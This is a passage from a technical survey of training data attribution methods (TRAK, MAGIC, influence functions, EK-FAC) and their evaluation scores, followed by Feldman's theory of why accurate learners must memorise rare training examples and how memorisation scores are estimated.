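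Adding scores cannot represent redundancy either. Suppose the network labels the test image correctly if it was trained on at least one of the two nearly identical tree frog photographs described at the start. Each copy then matters only when the other is missing. In a random half of the data, that happens half the time, so the best-fitting score for each copy is half the full effect. If the subsets leave out only 1% of the data, the best score is a hundredth of the full effect. Scores that predict well for one subset size may therefore do worse for another. Park and colleagues checked this on CIFAR's cats and dogs. Scores computed from networks trained on half the data also predicted the outputs of networks trained on three-quarters of it, though somewhat less accurately.

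### TRAK and the low scores of earlier methods

The paper that introduced the LDS also introduced an attribution method, TRAK. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression, a model for which the influence function works well. Near the final parameters, the output f changes roughly in proportion to each parameter, so the gradient of f on a training example can serve as that example's list of input features. Park and colleagues shrink each list by random projection, to between 4,000 and 20,000 numbers in most of their experiments. Write φ(z) for the projected gradient, Φ for the table that has one such list per training example, and p(z) for the probability the network gives to the correct label of z. Then

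TRAK(z, z′) = φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p(z))

By the chain rule, φ(z)(1 − p(z)) is the projected loss gradient of z with its sign reversed. Without the matrix in the middle, TRAK would therefore be much like TracIn at the final checkpoint. The matrix serves the same purpose as the inverse Hessian, since it gives less weight to directions in which many training examples have large gradients. Park and colleagues found the matrix critical to TRAK's accuracy. They then average over networks trained on different random subsets, and for datasets with many classes they set the smallest scores to zero.

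The table gives the LDS of four methods and, in brackets, the number of trained networks each used. *Datamodels* are regressions that predict a network's output from its training subset, and researchers fit them to thousands of retrained networks. QNLI is a task in which a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

| Dataset | TracIn | Influence function | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
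| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TracIn's score on ImageNet is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error of 0.006. The conditions did not suit TracIn, because the CIFAR-10 networks used momentum and a peak learning rate of 0.5, which both break its assumptions, and random projection cut the gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers. But the obvious remedies did not help much, since the CIFAR-10 score is already an average over 20 networks and using more checkpoints made little difference.

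Dividing by gradient length made no difference either, although in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments it mostly gave better results when they removed the top-ranked images. These findings are compatible because dividing by length moves a few high-loss examples down the ranking, which matters a lot for a list of five or fifty images but may hardly affect a sum over 25,000.

Park and colleagues applied the influence function to the last layer only, because with more layers the software either ran out of memory or failed to invert the Hessian. Their figures for it are therefore weak evidence about influence functions in general. A year later, Bae, Lin and colleagues reported in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* that SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than existing methods did on regression, image and text tasks.

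### Near-perfect predictions from MAGIC

In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom raised scores on this test from weak to almost perfect with a method called MAGIC. They left out a random 1% of the training data at a time and used the loss on each test example as the output. For ResNet-9, a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96. The better of TRAK and an influence function using the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian reached about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. On a sample of 32 multiple-choice questions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other two methods did no better than guessing.

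MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, which the LDS does not test. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

An independent group has since reproduced the result. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution library from the research organisation EleutherAI that includes the first open-source version of MAGIC. The group fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, as Ilyas and Engstrom had done in another experiment, and tested four methods on 50 passages with 400 retrained models. TrackStar is an influence function that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets. The last column gives the ordinary correlation, which depends on the values as well as their order.

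| Method | LDS | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The margin of error is 0.039 for SOURCE's LDS and at most 0.015 for the others, which is too small to change the order of the methods. Methods that track the training run more closely rank higher, and Quirke and colleagues recommend using the method closest to full unrolling that is feasible.

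However, these runs are short. Ilyas and Engstrom's version of the task trains on 4,608 passages for four epochs, which is only 288 steps at Quirke and colleagues' batch size of 64. All the language-model results come from fine-tuning. A straight-line estimate could be far less accurate over the hundreds of thousands of steps it takes to train a large language model from scratch.

MAGIC's LDS was also lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data, but its near-perfect scores at 1% suggest that no other additive method could do much better for small removals.

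### Removing the examples at the top

Removing training examples at random rarely takes out many of the most influential ones, so some researchers also remove those on purpose. Park and colleagues did this for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 test pairs of an image and a caption, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, retrained ten models and measured how much the match between image and caption weakened. On their normalised scale, the match fell by 0.36 when they used TRAK scores and by 0.04 when they used TracIn scores. Removing the 400 training pairs most similar to the test pair, as measured by CLIP, lowered it by 0.11, so TracIn did worse than a simple measure of similarity.

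Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test of MAGIC on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), most of them from texts related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that scored highest raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. This shows that the highest-scoring tenth matters far more as a group than a random tenth, but not that MAGIC ranks the tokens within that group correctly.

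### How much of the gap comes from the fixed seed

No attribution score can predict the part of a network's output that depends on the random seed. Write w for a choice of training data, f(w) for the output after training on it, and f̂(w) for the prediction. The average squared error over random seeds splits into two parts:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The E stands for the average over seeds. The first term measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome, and a better method can reduce it. The rest is the variance between seeds, which is the same for every method. If the loss on a photograph is 0.2 with half the seeds and 0.6 with the other half, the best prediction is 0.4, and its average squared error is still 0.04.

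This noise also limits the LDS. Suppose the average output has a variance of 1 between half-size subsets, and the output for a given subset has a variance of 4 between seeds. Scores that predict the averages perfectly then have a correlation of 1/√5, or 0.45, with the outputs of single runs. Averaging five runs per subset raises the limit to 0.75. If the subsets leave out only 1% of the data and each example's effect stays the same, the variance between subsets is about 25 times smaller, and the limit with five runs drops to 0.22. No method could have achieved a measured LDS of 0.96 under these conditions.

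Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by retraining with the same random choices as the run that MAGIC differentiates. They call this *single-model* attribution because it predicts how one particular network would have behaved with different training data. With no variance between seeds, a perfect score becomes possible.

A difference in aims might explain the low scores of TRAK and EK-FAC. Noise cannot, because all the methods in their comparison had to predict the same noise-free outcomes. The effect of removing some data is partly shared by all seeds and partly specific to each one. MAGIC follows the actual training run, so it captures both parts. TRAK averages over several networks, and Bae and colleagues' paper on SOURCE likewise defines attribution as explaining the expected output over the randomness in training. A method that predicted only the shared part, even perfectly, would still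 score below 1 when tested on a single model.

This explanation requires the seed-specific part to be very large. A correlation of 0.25 means the predictions account for about a sixteenth of the variance. If TRAK or EK-FAC had predicted the common part perfectly, the seed-specific part would need 15 times the variance of the common part. A comparison with losses averaged over many seeds would show whether the explanation is correct, but Ilyas and Engstrom report none.

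The available evidence suggests that the other methods' inaccuracy explains more of MAGIC's lead than the fixed seed does, although MAGIC needs the fixed seed to score close to 1. Park and colleagues' test averages over five seeds, which favours methods that try to predict the average, yet TRAK scored only 0.27 on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks and about 0.36 with 100. Some noise remains in an average of five, so these scores understate TRAK's accuracy, though probably not by enough to bring it near MAGIC's. In the GPT-2 experiment, every run starts from the same pre-trained model, which removes one of the main causes of variation between seeds, but SOURCE and EK-FAC still scored only 0.39 and 0.26.

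Averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give the average effect, but each seed needs its own training run and a backward pass for every test example. A method that estimates only the average effect cannot recover the effect for a particular seed.

### Predicting a distribution of outcomes

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) considers how removing an example changes the whole range of outcomes, rather than fixing the seed or averaging over it. It defines an example's influence as the difference between the probability distributions of a network's output over random training runs with and without the example. This can be a difference in means, a difference in variances, or a distance between the full distributions.

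Suppose every model trained with a certain image gives a test image's correct label a probability of 0.9. Without that training image, half the models give 0.8 and half give 1. The mean is 0.9 either way, but removing the training image makes the outcome depend on the seed and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.1. The LDS, as Park and colleagues define it, averages the outputs for each subset, so it cannot detect this effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS that use other measures of difference.

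In a small regression problem with one input, removing one data point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, retraining confirmed that removing selected training images made a network's output vary less between runs, as predicted.

To predict the new distribution without retraining, they train several networks on the full data and shift each one by its own unrolled derivative. On a dataset of concrete samples, the distribution they predicted for a reduced training set was closer to the results of actual retraining than the original distribution. The influence function can replace the unrolled derivative and takes less computation. They prove that if a run of stochastic gradient descent settles into a local minimum, with a learning rate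 that shrinks in the right way, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. This holds even when the loss has several minima. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

On their account, a leave-one-out test that compares a method's prediction with a single retrained network may fail because of noise in that training run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that common attribution methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well, which is a weaker requirement than predicting an individual run.

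### Settings and the inverse Hessian

The accuracy of these methods depends on choices that are hard to make in advance, such as the length of TRAK's projection. Park and colleagues found on CIFAR's cats and dogs that the LDS rises with the length of the projection and then falls, even though longer projections preserve the products of gradients better. They suspect that a short projection has a stabilising effect of its own. The best length also increases with the number of networks in the average, so no single length is always best.

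TRAK is less sensitive to how many training runs its checkpoints come from. With 100 checkpoints, its LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.355 when each came from a separate run and 0.329 when they came from only five runs. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more. With a lower-dimensional projection, 100 networks gave 0.308 after 25 epochs of training, 0.204 after five and 0.100 after one.

MAGIC also depends on the choice of a small constant. Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root becomes infinite as the average approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add the constant under the root to keep the derivatives from becoming too large. Quirke and colleagues describe this constant as sensitive, and used a value 100 times larger in their GPT-2 experiment.

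People can choose such settings by trying several values and keeping the one with the best LDS, but this requires retraining hundreds of networks. Anyone with enough compute to do that would have less need of an approximate attribution method. For a large model, people usually have to reuse settings from smaller experiments and hope they still work.

Influence functions have the further problem of computing H⁻¹g, the inverse Hessian times a gradient. A common method starts from a guess x and repeats the step

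x ← x + α(g − Hx)

until Hx equals g. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of curvature h by 1 − αh. If the curvatures range from 0.1 to 10 and α is 0.1, the steepest direction is correct after one step, but the flattest keeps 99% of its error each time and needs about 460 steps to get within 1%. Park and colleagues ran 5,000 steps for their influence function and found that more steps improved the results significantly. Stopping too early leaves out part of the answer in flat directions, which is also where an example's effect lasts longest.

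EK-FAC avoids the repeated steps by inverting a simplified Hessian directly, but the simplification causes errors. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines the approaches in a method called ASTRA, which replaces the constant α with EK-FAC's approximate inverse. If that approximation is within 20% of the truth in every direction, each step removes at least 80% of the remaining error, so three steps are enough to get within 1%. The more accurate products also improved the attribution scores. The gain is limited because even an exact inverse Hessian describes only the end of training.

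### When only the final model is available

TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC all need information from the training run. Companies that publish a language model's weights usually release only the final version. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue that without the training algorithm, attribution should measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, since nobody can find out how the model would have turned out without that example. They propose training the model further and using the example's effect on the result as the standard for sensitivity. The extra steps can confuse the comparison, as in Koh and Liang's test, so they adjust the results and average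 them.

They showed that existing gradient-based methods all approximate the outcome of further training in different ways, and compared the approximations on tabular, image and text data. Methods that use gradients without a Hessian were sometimes very accurate, but became less accurate as further training went on. This decline is expected from the geometric series used earlier to compare TracIn with the influence function, because adding up gradients is exact for a single step but overshoots in steep directions after many.

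By the same reasoning, the influence function should be poor at first and good later. Wei and colleagues found that its accuracy was indeed steadier, but lower than they had expected. This could be because the series assumes constant curvature, while the curvature of real networks changes during training, or because the inverse Hessian is approximate.

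## Feldman's argument that rare examples must be memorised

Attribution scores can show that a network depends heavily on one odd photograph, but not why a good training procedure would produce such a network. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a learner that doesn't fit its outliers will be noticeably less accurate on new data. On the classical account, fitting an outlier is at best useless. Feldman's central theorem covers learning algorithms in general, so it doesn't depend on how neural networks work.

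### Rare subpopulations

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of *subpopulations*, groups of similar examples such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. The rare ones, known as the *long tail*, together make up a substantial share of the data. He points to a dataset of annotated scenes in which a few kinds of object appear very often and most appear rarely. The different views of a single class, such as buses or people, follow the same pattern.

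The learner is not given the frequency of any particular subpopulation, and it may be unable to label a subpopulation's members correctly until it has trained on one. Suppose a training set of n images includes just one tree frog photographed from below. That image is a *singleton*, the only example from its subpopulation. If about one new image in n shows a tree frog from below, learning this label raises accuracy on new images by about 1/n. If only one in a billion does, learning it barely raises accuracy. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner has to fit both kinds of singleton or risk missing the useful ones.

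In one of Feldman's examples, with n set to 1,000, half of all images come from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a million. A training set of 1,000 images then has about 184 singletons from the more common subpopulations and 500 from the rarer ones. A learner given the frequencies could ignore those 500 and lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it has 684 singletons that each have a 27% chance of coming from a more common subpopulation and so being worth learning. If it gets 500 of them wrong, it loses more than 13 points on average.

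Standard bounds on a learner's error on new data would lead to the wrong choice here. A bound that does not depend on how frequencies are distributed must also hold when every singleton is an outlier, so someone who used it to decide how many labels to memorise would fit none of the singletons.

### The cost of leaving a singleton unfitted

In the basic version of the theorem, each subpopulation is a single point with one correct label. Write err(A) for the expected error of a learner A on new data and opt for the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve. Then

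err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and E is the average over the *prior*, the distribution of frequencies before anyone has seen the data. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n draws with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Bayes' rule weights each possible frequency by this probability, and the weighted average, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n.

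The proof assumes that labels are independent of frequencies. A learner's mistake on a singleton then carries no information about how common its subpopulation is, so each mistake adds τ₁ to the expected error on new data. The best strategy is to give every training example its observed label and guess the most likely label everywhere else. The formula is an inequality because a learner may also guess worse than it could on subpopulations it has never seen. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

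Feldman measures the excess error against the best possible algorithm, not the best in some family of models. That algorithm doesn't need the prior as an input, because fitting every training example is optimal whatever the frequencies are.

### A case with 50,000 examples

Feldman calculates the extra error from not fitting singletons when subpopulations follow a *Zipf distribution*, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, τ₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once, is about 0.47/n. This is below its observed frequency of 1/n because rare subpopulations far outnumber common ones. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons.

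Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 gives an excess error of 8.0%, whereas Feldman gives about 7% for ten equally common classes. The figures differ because a learner that ignores the singletons still labels a tenth of them correctly by chance, which reduces the excess error to 0.9 × 8.0%, or 7.2%. With two classes, half the guesses are right, and the excess error falls to 4%, which matches his figure. The same correction applies to the optimal error. About 17% of new data comes from subpopulations that the training set missed, and guessing their labels among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten, which gives an error of 15.3%, compared with his figure of about 15%.

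Even under the same Zipf frequencies, much of the memorising adds little accuracy. About 57% of the singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency below 1/(3n), and fitting them provides only 22% of the gain in accuracy.

### Wrong labels

Some labels in real datasets are wrong, so fitting all of them is not always best. Feldman extends the theorem by giving each singleton a *margin*. Given all the training data, the margin is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. Leaving the singleton unfitted then adds τ₁ times the margin to the expected error.

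Suppose someone replaces a fifth of the labels in the ten-class Zipf case with random ones, some of which are correct. The observed label on a singleton is then correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.80. Ignoring the singletons now raises the error by 5.8 points instead of 7.2. Although almost a fifth of the singletons' labels are wrong, the learner should still fit every one, because the observed label is the best guess.

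If a tree frog is mislabelled "truck" among dozens of correctly labelled tree frogs, the other photographs show that the label is wrong, so the margin is zero and fitting the label can do harm. Many of the false labels that Pruthi and colleagues planted in CIFAR-10 were probably of this kind, and the theorem gives no reason to fit them. Feldman's explanation for why networks fit such labels anyway is that errors in the usual benchmarks are few and mostly affect atypical examples, so engineers have tuned their algorithms to memorise aggressively.

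### From single points to photographs

Real photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the prediction on a training image has no direct effect on test accuracy. One could add to any network a lookup table that mislabels exactly the training images, without changing its accuracy on new images. The theorem therefore needs a link between the prediction on a training image and the predictions on other images in its subpopulation.

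Feldman calls this link *coupling* and measures its strength by a number λ between 0 and 1. The probability distribution of the learner's prediction on a training image may differ by at most 1 − λ from that of its prediction on a random new image from the same subpopulation. Each unfitted singleton then adds λτ₁ to the error, instead of τ₁. If λ is 0.5, the 7.2 points in the Zipf case fall to 3.6.

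Coupling is perfect for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided the subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman also proves that it is strong for certain linear classifiers when examples from different subpopulations are almost at right angles to each other. In his example, about n² features are enough to ensure this for n training images, or 2.5 billion features for 50,000 images. Fewer may suffice, but the last layer of ResNet-50 has only 2,048. For deep networks, he argues only that coupling is likely, because their last hidden layer behaves partly like a nearest-neighbour rule and partly like a linear classifier.

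### From fitting to memorising

A learner can fit an example without memorising it if the rest of the data already predicts the label. To separate the two, Feldman defines the *memorisation score* of example i in a training set S:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on S) − P(correct on example i after training on S without i)

If the other examples give no information about a singleton's label, a learner choosing among ten classes gets it right a tenth of the time without training on it. If the learner always gets it right after training on it, the singleton's memorisation score is the difference between the two accuracies, 0.9.

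Averaged over random training sets, the score has a simple relation to accuracy:

average memorisation score = expected training accuracy − expected test accuracy after training on n − 1 examples

This follows from the definition, because an example left out of training is equivalent to a new example from the same source. (Feldman's paper prints the difference with the opposite sign.) With true labels, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained without regularisation, did about 14 points better on training images than on test images. Its average score must therefore have been around 0.14, equivalent to fully memorising about 7,000 of the 50,000 training labels. With random labels, the average was about 0.90. The average score measures how much a network memorises but not whether memorising helps, since the network with random labels memorised far more and learned nothing useful.

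### Where the argument can fail

The 7-point increase in error from not memorising in the Zipf case assumes that singletons' labels are unpredictable. If the rest of the data predicts a singleton's label correctly with probability p, the increase falls to about 8.0 × (1 − p) points, or 0.8 points when p is 0.9. For example, a network may well recognise a tree frog from below because it has seen other frogs from below and tree frogs from the side. The 7-point figure therefore illustrates how large the effect can be and is not an estimate for CIFAR-10. Feldman adds that labels can also be unpredictable when a simple rule exists but no practical algorithm can find it.

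The argument also requires a substantial share of the data to come from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that without such subpopulations, leaving singletons unfitted adds very little to the expected error, even if the training set is full of them. Suppose n is 50,000, half the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies below 1/(2n²), and the other half comes from subpopulations with frequencies above about 25/n. This distribution has a long tail, and about half the training examples are singletons, but leaving all of them unfitted raises the expected error by at most 1/n. The frequencies that matter also depend on the size of the dataset, since a subpopulation too rare to be worth learning from 50,000 images may be worth learning from five million.

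These frequencies are hard to measure because, as Feldman notes, subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and need not match categories that people would recognise. Nobody can therefore calculate τ₁ for a real image collection by counting species and camera angles. Researchers can, however, test whether memorised examples help with similar test examples, as Feldman and Zhang later did.

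Feldman's argument also assumes that outliers and useful rare examples look alike, which is open to doubt. In his model, a singleton's appearance carries no information about its frequency. In real data it often does, since a photograph ruined by a camera fault looks different from a clear picture of an unusual frog. A learner that could recognise such faults could skip those images with little loss of accuracy. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that existing work groups atypical examples with noise, although memorising atypical examples can improve fairness and memorising noise harms robustness and privacy. They want training methods to distinguish rare classes, atypical examples within a class, and noise. The theorem still holds for learners that cannot make these distinctions, but extra information about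 which examples are faulty would reduce the amount of memorisation that accuracy requires.

### Harmless or necessary

Other theorists have studied why fitting the training data perfectly, or *interpolating* it, often does so little harm to accuracy on new data. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which fits every training label, has a limited error rate on new data. More recent work on *benign overfitting* shows that some interpolating methods reach the best possible accuracy as the dataset grows, even with noisy labels.

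Feldman points out that for the problems in this literature, other algorithms do as well or better without interpolating. The results therefore explain why interpolation can be harmless, but not why the most accurate image classifiers interpolate. His theorem gives a reason when the data has a long tail. Both explanations could apply to the same network, which would need to fit some labels to be accurate and could fit others without losing accuracy.

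Another explanation is that models interpolate their training data as a by-product of efficient training, because gradient descent converges faster when one set of parameters can fit every example. Feldman replies that interpolation does not seem to affect training speed much, and that methods such as boosting and nearest neighbours interpolate without gradient descent.

### Memorising irrelevant details

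Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which contain little information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that on some tasks an accurate learner must also store nearly everything else about its singletons, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of these tasks, the learner has to name the subpopulation that a new example comes from. Each subpopulation fixes the values of a few yes-or-no features, and the rest are coin flips. Suppose there are 1,000 singletons with 10,000 features each, and each subpopulation fixes about 345 features. Two examples from the same subpopulation agree on about 5,170 features, while two unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, give or take 50. The learner cannot tell from one example which features are fixed, so it has to compare all 10,000. If it stores only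 half of them, about seven of the 999 unrelated singletons will typically match a new example as closely as the right one does, compared with 0.3 if it stores them all.

Brown and colleagues make this precise by measuring how much an observer who knows the true distribution of the data, but has not seen the training set, would learn about that set from the finished model. For n examples with d features each, the amount is proportional to nd bits, so the model contains a constant fraction of the entire dataset. None of this information is about the task, because the observer already knew everything about the task. With enough data, a far smaller model would be sufficient.

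The result does not guarantee that an attacker could extract the information with a reasonable amount of computation. On synthetic data of this kind, though, simple attacks on trained classifiers recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits on average. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner cannot tell apart.

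### How more examples reduce memorisation

The 2020 result applies only to subpopulations with a single example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) analyse subpopulations with more examples in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In their main problem, the learner must distinguish points in one cluster from background points, where the cluster is a d-dimensional bell curve around an unknown centre. Given n examples from the cluster, any accurate learner must memorise on the order of d/n bits about them beyond what it learns about the cluster itself, so ten examples require about a tenth as much memorisation as one.

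In the proof, a model needs some minimum amount of information about a new example from the cluster to classify it. The model gets this information only through the training examples, which are only weakly correlated with the new one. At most about n/d of the model's information about its training data can therefore also be information about the new example. To reach the minimum, the model must hold at least d/n bits of information about its training data.

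A simple algorithm comes close to this limit by averaging the n training examples and keeping only about d/n coordinates of the average. Averaging reduces noise, so each coordinate is more informative and fewer are enough for the classifier. This works when n is below roughly the square root of d. In a version of the problem with binary features, the need to memorise almost vanishes once n is somewhat larger than the square root of d.

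On Brown and colleagues' task, the requirement falls much faster, by about a factor of four with each further example, because an irrelevant feature soon takes different values in different examples and the learner can then discard it. Feldman and colleagues also extend the analysis to mixtures of many clusters, where the amount each cluster adds to the total depends on how many examples it has. Clusters with a single example add the most, but those with two or three also add to it, so the boundary between memorising and learning a general pattern is gradual.

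*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) studies a related measure of roughly how easily someone could identify the training examples from the model. According to Feldman and colleagues, the paper proves a lower bound on this measure for a broad class of optimisation problems. The bound shows that the measure is too large to explain how well learners are known to generalise on those problems. The measure can never exceed the number of training examples, however many features each has, so the bound is not directly comparable with the d/n result.

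### Combining features seen once

In Feldman's theorem, memorising the only training example from a subpopulation helps only with new examples from that subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising can also help with combinations of rare features that never appeared together in training.

They study a linear model in which the correct output is the sum of the coefficients of the features present, each with a plus or minus sign. Each example has only a few features, and the feature frequencies follow a power law. When a training example contains a rare feature A along with several common ones, the model can work out the common features' coefficients from the many other examples that contain them, so the rest of the output must be due to A. If the model learns the coefficient of B from another example in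 the same way, it can predict the output for an example that contains both A and B.

The coefficients of two rare features can't be learned separately if each feature appears only once and both are in the same training example, because the data then determines only their combined effect. Much of the proof therefore shows that most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If labels contain random noise with variance σ², each coefficient learned from a single example includes that example's noise. The expected squared error on a combination of t such features is then at most about tσ². For three rare features and a noise variance of 0.01, this bound is about 0.03. A model that had not learned those features at all would have an error of about 3 if their coefficients were around 1.

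The result suggests that τ₁ can understate the value of memorising. A particular combination of rare features may be far rarer than 1/n, so Feldman's calculation would assign it no value, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. The result is limited because it relies on a linear model, which combines features correctly by construction. Applying it to a neural network requires assuming that the network can do the same, and Zhou and colleagues found that this ability depends on the architecture.

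### The unequal cost of limiting memorisation

If accuracy requires memorisation, anything that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy, and more so for groups with more of their data in the tail. *Differential privacy* limits memorisation by restricting how much any one training example can change the probabilities of a learner's outputs. In the simplest case, changing one label can multiply the probability of any prediction by at most e^ε, where the number ε sets how strict the limit is. If a singleton's label is otherwise unpredictable among ten classes, a private learner can get it right with probability at most e^ε/10. Setting ε to ln 6, about 1.8, gives 0.6, the same as capping every memorisation score at 0.5.

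Feldman calculates the effect of this cap for three groups with Zipf frequencies and ten classes.

| Subpopulations in the group | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A group with the same variety but a fifth of the data loses more than twice as much accuracy. A group with the same amount of data spread over five times as many subpopulations does too, so a large group can also be at a disadvantage if it is varied enough. The order is reversed in relative terms, since the cap raises the error of the best-represented group by more than 80% and that of the smallest group by about 30%. Whether privacy harms the smaller group more therefore depends on whether one measures the number of additional mistakes or the percentage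 increase in error.

The privacy result is proven, but only for fairly strict guarantees. With ten classes, the bound drops to zero once ε reaches ln 10, or about 2.3, so the theorem does not establish any loss of accuracy under looser guarantees. For model compression and regularisation, Feldman relies on a cruder picture, which he calls somewhat simplistic. Such methods fit an unusual label only if the reduction in training error is worth the extra capacity, and for a lone example it often isn't. This makes an uneven loss of accuracy plausible but does not quantify it for any particular compression method.

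Feldman suggests balancing the loss of accuracy across groups by using weaker compression, or a looser privacy guarantee, for the groups that lose most. Loosening the privacy guarantee is uncomfortable because, as Brown and colleagues point out, the examples an accurate learner has to memorise, unique records from small subpopulations, are also the ones most likely to be sensitive.

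## Estimating memorisation by training on random subsets

If Feldman's theory applies to real networks, some training images should have high memorisation scores, and memorising them should help with similar new images. Checking this requires a score for every training image. Feldman and Zhang begin with a general measure of influence on accuracy. For a training example i and any labelled example z,

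infl(i, z) = P(correct on z after training on S) − P(correct on z after training on S without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. If z is a test photograph, this is leave-one-out influence with accuracy in place of the loss. If z is example i, this is the memorisation score, so memorisation is an example's self-influence on accuracy. Unlike TracIn self-influence, the score has a natural scale. A score of 0.7 means that training on the image raised the chance that the model labels it correctly by 70 percentage points.

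### One set of networks for every image

Estimating these probabilities directly to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs for each omitted image, or n/σ² for all n images. This is wasteful because a network trained without one tree frog photograph shows only the effect of omitting that photograph.

Feldman and Zhang instead leave out many images at once. A network trained on a random 35,000 of 50,000 images shows what happens without each of the 15,000 missing images and with each of the rest. Their algorithm has four steps:

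1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each with m of the n examples.
2. Train one network on each subset, and record which training and test examples it labels correctly.
3. For each training example i, separate the networks trained with i from those trained without it. The memorisation estimate is the share of the first group that labels i correctly, minus that share in the second group.
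4. For each training example i and test example j, compare the same two groups of networks on j. The difference is the estimated influence of i on j.

Suppose 4,000 networks are each trained on a random subset containing 70% of the data. A given tree frog photograph is then in about 2,800 subsets and missing from about 1,200. If 2,772 networks in the first group and 360 in the second label it "frog", its memorisation score is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69.

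The two groups also differ in which other images they trained on, but only at random, so these differences average out, and pairs of networks whose training sets differ only in the frog are unnecessary. The same networks also provide influence estimates for all 500 million pairings of the 50,000 training images with the 10,000 test images, without any more training.

### How accurate the estimates are

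Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + ½ exp(−pt/16)

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The first two terms are the sampling errors of the two groups of networks. The last covers the unlikely case that chance leaves a group much too small. Only the ratio of m to n appears in the bound, so an error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs whether the training set has 50,000 images or a million.

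With 70% subsets, p is 0.3. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 with 50,000 training images in 100 classes. The first two terms are then 1/1,200 + 1/2,800, or 0.0012, and the third is negligible. Taking the square root gives a standard error of at most about 0.035. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, which raises the bound to about 0.049.

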